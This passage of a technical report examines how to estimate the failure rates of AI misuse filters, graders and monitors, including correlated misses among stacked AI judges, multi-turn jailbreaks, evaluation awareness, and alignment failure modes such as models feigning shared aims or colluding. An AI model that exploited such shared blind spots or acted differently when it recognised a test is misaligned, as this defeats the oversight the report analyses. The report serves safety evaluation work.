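The correction also gets worse as its denominator, known as Youden's J, shrinks. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², and cites a finding from epidemiology that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Fiedler also tested whether a grader's error rates carry over from one model to another. On biology questions from a standard exam benchmark, one grader's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models with the same error rates could lead to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was the stronger one.

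A developer who adds a filter may run into the same problem. The filter removes the most obvious harmful answers, so the ones left for the grader may be harder to judge, and error rates measured before the change no longer apply. The developer needs new labels from the changed system. An alternative estimator, PPI++, builds this in:

estimate = rate in the human-labelled cases + λ × (grader's rate on all cases − grader's rate on the labelled cases)

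The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. Fiedler found that this method performed better with poor graders, partly because it requires labels from the system under test. But with a true miss rate of 0.1%, 1,000 labelled cases would contain about one miss, so the human labels would still provide little information about how rare misses are.

### How often AI graders are wrong

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated grader with people who read every transcript in full. Both assessed an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the grader caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewers confirmed, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the grader marked none as failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound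 on its sensitivity to such defects is about 13%. The correction cannot help here, because when the reported failure rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or less whatever the true rate is.

In most of these failures, the AI grader had noticed the defect. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faults in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. But the scoring scheme had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The grader filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice, and the check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores. A developer who had measured only how well the grader notices defects would have greatly overestimated the sensitivity of the whole grading process.

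The study covers one product and uses simulated conversations, and most of the defects were mistakes in orders, with few safety problems. Zhang and colleagues also say that they sampled the kinds of conversation where the check is weakest. The figures therefore do not transfer to a misuse filter. However, a misuse filter may share the check's main weakness, which was missing defects that showed only across several turns, because harmful requests can also be spread over a conversation. Human reviewers overlook defects too. When two reviewers independently labelled 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found nine.

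Graders can also fail runs that should pass. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* describes a Google test of a coding agent on 11 prompts, in which an AI grader that read only the agent's final answers failed three runs that had met the criterion. For example, an agent may check a command before running it, as the criterion requires, but not mention the check in its answer. Grading such a test properly requires a log of what the agent did.

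Kumari reports Anthropic's caution that an AI grader may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because the answer also includes a warning. Errors like this are hard to notice when the same grader produces the training labels. Huang and colleagues trained their own AI judge to label answers, trained the filter to predict those labels, and then scored the filter's risk estimates against them. Their calibration results are good, but they measure agreement with the judge, so any type of harm the judge overlooks would not count against the filter.

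### Test cases and real misuse

A reported miss rate is an average over the kinds of request in the test set. Suppose half the test cases are single prompts, of which the filter misses 1%, and half are long conversations, of which it misses 20%. The reported rate is 10.5%. If nine in ten real attempts are long conversations, the true rate is 18.1%, and running more tests in the original proportions will not correct the error. Misusers also learn which approach works, so the rate will drift towards 20% over time. A developer can guard against this by reporting the rate for each kind of request and using the worst one in the safety case. That covers any mixture of the kinds tested, but not kinds missing from the test set.

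Anthropic's main criticism of current practice concerns this difference. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari describes its example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner, through a series of questions that may each look harmless. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and react to the answers, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. This is more realistic than a fixed list of prompts, but the result depends on how well the simulated user imitates a determined person.

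Written test cases also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a benchmark of 995 prompts from conversations in which people had attacked 12 configurations of Anthropic's models. Evaluators have since reused the prompts as a fixed test for 81 models. Unlike the original attackers, who could change tactics when a model refused, the recorded prompts stay the same whatever a new model answers. The lab lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. Developers may also have trained on the prompts, deliberately or not, which is why Anthropic advises developers to use new and varied test data. The same problem arises when a developer repairs a filter using the cases it missed and then retests it on those cases.

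Human testers approximate real misuse better than automated attacks do. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported that defences that almost never failed against automated attacks did not hold up against people who attacked over several turns. But hired testers work limited hours and usually have no use for the harmful answer. A tester who works for one afternoon cannot reproduce the weeks-long attempts in the misuse case of Clymer and colleagues. Hired testers may also be more skilled than most misusers, in which case their success rate overstates the risk from novices.

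The failure rate of refusal training is also hard to measure because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

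It is not obvious whether tests overstate or understate a safeguard's failure rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests overstated how often those models ignored warnings. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more reliable for ranking models than for estimating a failure rate. A safety case that relies on a threshold, such as "under 20 successful attempts a year", needs the failure rate.

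### Auditing live traffic

After release, the developer can measure misses by having someone check a random sample of what the filter let through. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions and the filter passes 980,000 of them. Auditors check a random 5% of those, or 49,000 actions, and find ten that the filter should have stopped. Dividing by 0.05 gives an estimate of 200 misses in all. The exact 95% interval for a count of ten runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the interval for the total is about 96 to 368. If the auditors had found none, the upper limit by the rule of three would still be 60 misses in all.

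The auditors' errors matter just as much. If they overlook half of what the filter overlooks, perhaps because both look for the same signs, the estimate has to be doubled to 400. An AI auditor that wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless actions would report 49 false misses on top of the ten real ones, so a person should confirm each finding.

The developer can estimate how much the auditors overlook by planting known misses in the sample. If the auditors find 10 of 20 planted cases, their estimated sensitivity is 50%, with an interval from 27% to 73%. That uncertainty alone puts the total number of misses between about 275 and 735, before adding the audit's sampling error. The method is also limited because the developer can plant only the kinds of miss that someone has already discovered.

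The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the filter passes, so even an accurate count of 200 misses is not enough to calculate it. The filter blocked 20,000 actions. If all of them were harmful, the miss rate is 200 out of 20,200, or 1%. If 18,000 of the blocks were false alarms, it is 200 out of 2,200, or 9%. The developer therefore has to audit a sample of the blocked actions as well. Dividing the 200 misses by the 980,000 passed actions gives the share of passed actions that were harmful, 0.02%. That share would be just as low if the filter did nothing and hardly anyone attempted harm.

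An audit avoids artificial test cases, but it covers only misuse that has already occurred. OpenAI points out that rare failures may take long observation to detect, and that safeguards which block actions limit what the company can learn about how a model would behave without them. Checking more traffic reduces only the sampling error. If the auditors checked all 980,000 passed actions, there would be no sampling error, but if they overlooked half of the 400 misses, they would still report only 200.

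## Why stacked safeguards fail together

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one layer will stop what another misses. If the layers fail independently, a miss by one does not change the chance that another misses the same request. The developer can then multiply the layers' miss rates to get the joint miss rate, which falls sharply with each new layer. In practice, though, requests that get past one layer are often hard for the others to detect too.

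### The tests that independence replaces

Suppose a developer tests three layers separately on 300 harmful requests each, and no layer misses any. By the rule of three, each miss rate is below about 1%. If the layers are independent, the developer can multiply the three rates and claim a joint miss rate of one in a million. To support that claim by testing the whole stack, the developer would need about three million requests without a miss. The developer has run only 900 tests, so the claim depends on the assumption that the layers are independent.

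Without the assumption, the same results show only that the joint miss rate is below about 1%, because a stack cannot miss more than its best layer does. The assumption therefore lowers the claimed limit by a factor of 10,000, and the tests provide no evidence for it. To find out whether two layers miss the same requests, the developer needs some requests that at least one of them missed, and these tests produced none.

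A weak link between two good layers is enough to spoil the multiplication. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two layers that receive the same requests:

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the miss rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. If both layers miss 10% of requests, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%. If both miss 1%, the same correlation raises it from 0.01% to about 0.11%, or about eleven times as high. In 300 tests of these 1% layers, the developer would expect 0.03 joint misses if the layers were independent and 0.3 if they were correlated, so the tests would probably show none in either case.

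### Some cases are hard for every layer

Two layers can fail together even if they share no faults. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their argument applies to safeguards if some harmful requests are harder to detect than others.

Let θ be the probability that a layer misses a particular request. Suppose two layers are alike, so θ is the same for both, and that on any given request they miss independently. The chance that both miss that request is θ × θ. The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all harmful requests, and by the definition of variance:

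joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The developer gets the first term by multiplying the two miss rates. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every request is equally hard. Two similar layers therefore do worse than two independent ones whenever some requests are harder than others.

Suppose each of two layers misses 82% of the hardest tenth of requests and 2% of the rest. Each layer's overall miss rate is 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2%, or 10%. The share of requests that get past both layers is 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or 6.8%, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates. The hard requests make up 10% of the total but 82% of those that get past the first layer, so the second layer misses about 68% of what reaches it, and adding more layers of the same kind reduces the combined miss rate only slowly.

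| Like layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 1.4% |

The example also shows that reducing misses on hard requests lowers the joint miss rate more than reducing misses on easy ones. If the developer eliminated every miss on easy requests, each layer's miss rate would fall from 10% to 8.2%, but the joint rate for two layers would fall only from 6.8% to 6.7%. If the developer instead halved the miss rate on hard requests, the joint rate would fall to 1.7%.

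Littlewood and Miller extended the argument in 1989 to designs that differ on purpose. Two such layers no longer find the same requests hard, so each has its own θ. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the resulting formula to AI models that write code and AI models that check it:

joint miss rate = average of θA × average of θB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to have trouble with the same requests, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose the second layer in the example still misses 82% of some tenth of requests, but a different tenth. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but only 0.36% of requests are now missed by both. Layers designed to differ can therefore do better than independent ones, but only if their weak spots differ, which different designs do not guarantee.

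Ghanem proposes measuring this with the ratio of the observed joint rate to the rate predicted if the layers were independent. The ratio is 6.8 for the two similar layers and 0.36 for the two that differ. It is specific to each pair and can change whenever either model does, so Ghanem recommends measuring it again after every update. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no experiment of its own and presents its claim about AI systems that build, defend and test software as a hypothesis.

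Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an openly available language model. They could not distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards' failures from the level they found with no safeguards, which suggests that much of the overlap came from the difficulty of the requests themselves. They also tested the safeguards one at a time and used the results to estimate how often they would fail together. These estimates were lower than the measured failure rate of the full stack in every comparison with enough data to tell.

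### One cause, several failures

In a common-cause failure, one event or fault defeats several layers at once. For example, a partner's interface might bypass both the filter and the monitor, or one outage might stop both. Engineers quantify this danger with the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), citing the international safety standard IEC 61508, defines it as the probability that a common cause defeats the other channels too.

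In the simplest version of the model, a share β of each layer's misses comes from a cause that defeats every layer, and the remaining misses are independent. For k layers with the same miss rate m, the joint miss rate is approximately:

joint miss rate ≈ β × m + ((1 − β) × m)^k

If the three layers each have a miss rate of 1%, and 5% of each layer's misses have a common cause, the first term is 0.05%, or 500 in a million. The second is less than one in a million, so nearly all of the joint risk comes from the common cause. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would shrink only the second term. To claim a total of about one in a million, the developer would have to show that the common cause accounts for no more than about one in 10,000 of each layer's misses.

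Hard cases need a different remedy. Closing the partner's interface or giving the monitor a separate power supply reduces β, but neither makes a well-disguised request easier to recognise. So a developer who finds joint misses in testing has to look at why each layer missed before deciding what to change.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In the best-known experiment on independence, published in 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same program separately. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

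In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Among the 18 programs written in Python, this happened 419 times, compared with 24 expected.

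Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many made the same geometry mistake. Some launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Written policies for AI safeguards could cause shared failures in a similar way, since two filters that follow the same unclear definition of harm may both allow what it fails to cover.

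Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of the 48 programs and let the majority decide each output. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. Voting thus removed the mistakes of a few bad programs but could not correct mistakes that two or more programs in a trio shared.

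The experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems with twelve models and reached a similar result. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%. Mixing models recovered part of the loss, and the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

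These percentages do not carry over directly to safeguards. A majority vote among three programs goes wrong if two of them make the same mistake, whereas a stack of three safeguards fails only if all three miss. Safeguards also face people trying to get past them, while the programs faced random inputs.

### A rule layer and four AI judges

Yang tested five layers of safeguards on 1,119 written examples of actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions that a safeguard should block. One layer consisted of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that receive the action and return a verdict of allow, warn, block or review.

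The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and one judge, Claude Opus, missed 10.5%. If these misses were independent, both would miss about eight of the same actions, and Yang found seven. A second judge, Claude Haiku, also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' misses were independent, they would both miss about six of the same actions, but they both missed 29. The results for the rule layer and the three Anthropic judges follow the same pattern.

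| Pair | Misses by each, of 560 | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + Haiku | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules + Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 |
| Haiku + Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |

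The last column is Yang's own measure, which he calls multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052. Dividing the natural log of the joint rate by that of g gives −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32, so the two judges together provide about as much protection as one and a third independent judges. The two similar layers in the hard-case example, with a joint rate of 6.8%, would score 1.17.

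Two independent layers score 2, and a score above 2 means they miss the same cases less often than chance would predict. The score is lowest when the stronger layer's misses all fall within the weaker one's. This minimum is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates, and it can be well above 1 if one layer is much weaker than the other. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each score. For the pairs in the table it lies between 1.00 and 1.12, so unequal miss rates do not explain the difference between the rule pairs and the judge pairs.

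Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added one from DeepSeek, and its pairs with the four original judges scored between 1.31 and 1.43. This fits Ghanem's argument that a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, because companies may train their models on similar public data. The rule layer differs more fundamentally because it matches text and uses no model output. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from cases that are hard for any judge, and the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

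### What a layer adds to a stack

Developers usually report how well a safeguard performs alone. Yang tested whether that figure predicts what the safeguard adds to three judges already in place. For each of the four possible trios, Yang counted the harmful actions that the trio missed and the safeguard caught. Yang then added up the four counts, so the same action can count more than once. In this comparison, a verdict of "review" counts as a miss.

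The rule layer and a fourth judge had similar miss rates on their own, 13.9% and 13.3%, but the rule layer added 86 catches and the judge added 22. Yang then extended the rule layer with a pack of rules for cloud computing. This cut the layer's miss rate to 11.1%, but it still added 86 catches. On the set of cases where the pack had nearly all of its effect, the judges had already caught every additional harmful action it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, still added nine catches.

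A safety case that credited the cloud pack with a 20% reduction in risk would be wrong for this stack, even though the 20% is accurate for the rule layer alone. The pack could still be useful if a judge were out of service. This one example shows that measuring a layer's accuracy on its own can mislead, but it does not show that better rules usually add nothing.

A verdict of "review" sends the action to a person, but Yang's study included no people to receive it. One judge, GPT-5.5, returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, more than any other layer. Yang scored every result twice, first counting "review" as a catch and then as a miss, and lists five conclusions that changed.

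| Finding | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' misses | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons that significantly favoured rules plus a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Catches that a fourth judge added | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for pairs that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

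Yang calls all five cases reversals, although the last three are changes of degree. In all five, counting an escalation for review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. Neither way of scoring is right for every deployment, because an escalation has no effect if nobody reads it. A developer therefore cannot state a joint miss rate without first measuring what the reviewers do.

### How far Yang's result extends

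With only seven joint misses, the exact 95% interval for the rule layer and Opus runs from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true joint miss rate could be nearly twice the 1.4% predicted under independence. Yang also ran a formal test for independence, but the data could not establish it for any of the rule pairs. The evidence shows only that Yang detected no link between the rule layer's misses and those of the judges.

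The mix of cases also affects the result. The examples came in three sets, all from the project that built the rule layer. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions on two of the sets but 53% on the third, which covered cloud services and other areas its rules did not target. The third set supplied 46 of the rule layer's 75 misses. When Yang adjusted for which set each case came from, the odds ratios for all four rule pairs were between 1.7 and 4.0, where 1 means no association and higher values mean the pair is more likely to fail together. None was statistically significant, but a deployment whose traffic resembled a single set might see more overlap than the pooled figures suggest.

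Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. The rule pairs' misses fell about halfway between complete overlap and independence, while the judge pairs' misses were still closer to complete overlap. The ranking of the two kinds of pair therefore held up better than the finding that rules and judges miss almost independently.

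Yang requested one version of Claude Opus for judging, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. The only sign of this was usually a field that recorded the model's name. A collection with fixed versions gave different miss rates for the individual judges but the same contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs.

All of these results come from written test cases, and no one was trying to defeat the layers. Adversaries who adapt can look for gaps that the layers share, so a score near 2 on Yang's cases is not evidence that two layers will miss independently in use.

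### Shared weaknesses in alignment methods

Refusal training is one of several methods for shaping how a model itself behaves, and a developer who combines such methods faces the same question about shared failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven of them:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer.
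- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model to judge answers against written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
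- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, and the combined result trains a stronger one.

They consider seven conditions under which a safety method might fail. The method may cost more than developers will pay. AI capabilities may become extreme or advance in jumps. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking an answer may be no easier than producing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. In their summary, "yes" means the method is prone to fail under that condition.

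| Method | Cost | Capability jumps | Early pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
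| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three methods that are easiest to add to current training (the first three rows) share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three methods alone carries high risk. They give the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide. For the similar layers in the hard-case example, the chance is between these extremes, at 1.4%.

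The comparison is a conceptual analysis, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. They ran no experiments, and the entries are their own judgements from the literature. Some entries are open to dispute even within the paper. For example, the summary marks iterated amplification as free of early pretence and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. The entries also give no probabilities, so a developer cannot turn them into a joint miss rate or a beta factor. Two methods that share one likely condition may be a worse combination than two that share three unlikely ones. The analysis leaves out monitoring, so it gives no estimate of how often refusal training and a monitor would fail together.

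The summary is useful for deciding what to test. It shows only one clear weakness shared by debate and representation engineering, the risk that good behaviour will not carry over to new situations, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two methods. They add that whether debate works in practice is still an open question, and that the benefit of combining the methods depends on their being compatible.

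## How a new safeguard can weaken the rest of the system

Adding a layer that only blocks cannot raise the risk if the other layers work as before, people make the same number of attempts, responders do the same work, and the developer offers the model to the same users.

When a new layer contributes little, a small change elsewhere in the system can cancel its benefit. In the residual-risk formula, adding a layer with miss rate m2 leaves the total unchanged if N × m1 grows by a factor of 1/m2. If a filter misses 10% of what reaches it, N × m1 would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. If the filter misses 90% because it has the same blind spots as the layers before it, growth of 11% is enough.

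### More engines, more fires

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He argued that extra protection can cause shared failures, lead people to rely on one another, and encourage them to take more risks.

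His example of a shared failure is a jet engine, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine keeps an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures take out every other engine. Suppose also that each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, which is far too high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Then, for n engines:

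chance of losing all engines = 1 − (1 − 0.004)^n + 0.006^n

| Engines | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% |
| 3 | 1.20% |
| 4 | 1.59% |

A second engine makes the aircraft safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than it was with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common external cause. An outage that stops every layer would have stopped the old ones anyway, so it limits how much a new layer can help but does not make the system worse. A fault that starts in the new layer can make the system worse by causing an old layer to fail. Suppose a developer adds a filter that also shortens long conversations before passing them to the assistant. If the filter cuts the sentence that would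 have made the assistant refuse, the assistant may answer a harmful request that it would have refused without the filter.

### People who rely on another layer

Unlike engines, people may put in less effort when they know they have backup. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. If 100 reviewers had each independently had a 5% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been about 0.6%. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch it, though the crash alone cannot show that.

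The same could happen in an AI company. Engineers may put off repairing a gap in the filter because they expect the monitor to catch those cases, and responders may take an alert less seriously because the request has already passed the filter. Norman adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. If the filter is too strict, staff could start using a test interface that neither the filter nor the monitor covers.

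Sagan's remaining concern is that people take more risk when they feel protected, which he calls overcompensation. He applies it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had doubted that the primary seal would close in time. Four senior managers supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary seal, which the cold also affected. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on procedures that had made known problems seem acceptable.

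A safeguard may lead an AI developer to take more risk by releasing a model it would otherwise have kept back. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $15 million and cause expected harm of $100 million, of which the developer would have to pay a fifth. The developer would lose $5 million, so it doesn't release the model. If a safeguard then halves the expected harm, the developer's share falls to $10 million and the release becomes profitable. The developer releases the model, and expected harm rises from zero to $50 million, even though the safeguard works as measured.

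### Whether the gain survives

Sagan did not conclude that nuclear sites should stop hiring guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the argument shows only that the number needs careful thought, and that the result depends on how strong the effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn kept the starting point but had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards succeed independently, the chance of stopping it is:

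| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thinks the first version is implausible, because many sites employ far more than six guards and the people who run them evidently don't find that protection collapses. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and it could assign two people to any task in which a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

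Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three of Sagan's effects. Only shared failure, in which attackers infiltrated the guard force, reduced security by itself. Shirking made that reduction worse, and overcompensation did not cause a reduction. Security reached the desired level when the simulated managers expanded their capacity to supervise as they added guards. The simulation uses assumed values throughout, so it shows how the effects could combine but not how large they are at any real site.

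Bunn proposes measuring the effects in exercises with mock attackers. He warns that guards are less likely to shirk during an exercise because they know it is under way. An announced test of an AI company's responders would have the same weakness.

Guest and colleagues are similarly confident that developers and governments can manage the problems they describe. They write about alignment work, which includes refusal training, and suggest outside audits, licences for risky releases and the ability to withdraw a model after release.

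### Ten thousand alarms

A new monitor can weaken an old one by adding to the responders' work. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The new monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9,999 false alarms and 90 real ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

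Suppose the company already had a less sensitive monitor, which caught 60 of the harmful actions and raised 100 false alarms. The company's responders can read 2,000 alarms in time to act, so they read all 160. The new monitor catches the same 60 actions plus 30 more, but its false alarms go into the same queue.

| Arrangement | Alarms | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
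| Old monitor only | 160 | 60 | 40 |
| Both monitors, alarms read in random order | 10,189 | 18 | 82 |
| Both monitors, old monitor's alarms read first | 10,189 | 66 | 34 |

The new monitor detects more harmful actions than the old one, but adding it doubles the number that succeed if responders read alarms in random order. If they read the old monitor's alarms first, adding the new one slightly reduces that number. A safety case that credited the new monitor with a 90% detection rate would be wrong in either case.

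The example also assumes that responders recognise every real alarm they read. A person who reads 50 alarms a day would see a real one about every two days, and may start to dismiss alarms out of habit. Bunn notes that nuclear security staff have to fight complacency when they guard against events that almost never happen, but does not give an error rate for people who read AI alerts. Reviewers can miss a lot even when problems are common, as they did in the coffee-order study by Zhang and colleagues. Planting known harmful cases in the queue, as in an audit of live traffic, would show how many the responders miss. However, planting too many would make real-looking alarms common, when the test is meant to study how responders perform when such alarms are rare.

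### Reducing one risk and raising another

A safeguard that changes the model itself can also affect risks it was not meant to address. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) applied six defences to each of three small open models from Meta and Google. Two defences targeted harmful content, two targeted bias and two targeted leaks of private data. They also tested 14 published models to which other researchers had already applied defences. For each of the 32 defended models, they measured the risks the defence did not target, in five runs with the defence and five without it.

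The analysis left out 26 comparisons in which the other risk started near zero and barely moved. In the remaining 166, that risk rose significantly in 83, fell significantly in 45, and showed no clear change in 38. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the 5% threshold.

In the 18 models to which the researchers applied defences themselves, the effect on other risks depended on what each defence targeted. Defences against bias raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times. Defences against harmful content raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times, while privacy defences raised them 11 times and lowered them 12 times.

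One of the privacy defences trained models to forget private data. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, failed to refuse 37% of misuse requests before this training and 50% after it. On the other two models, the defence lowered the share of misuse requests that weren't refused, by 12% and 16% of its starting value. A developer therefore can't assume that a side effect measured on one model will appear on another, or even go in the same direction.

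Simple tests missed some of the damage. One published model, which its developers had defended against harmful content, responded to direct requests for private information as it had before the defence. But when Meng and colleagues used a method designed to extract memorised email addresses, they found that leaks had risen by 60%. The model's agreement with stereotypes had risen by 156%.

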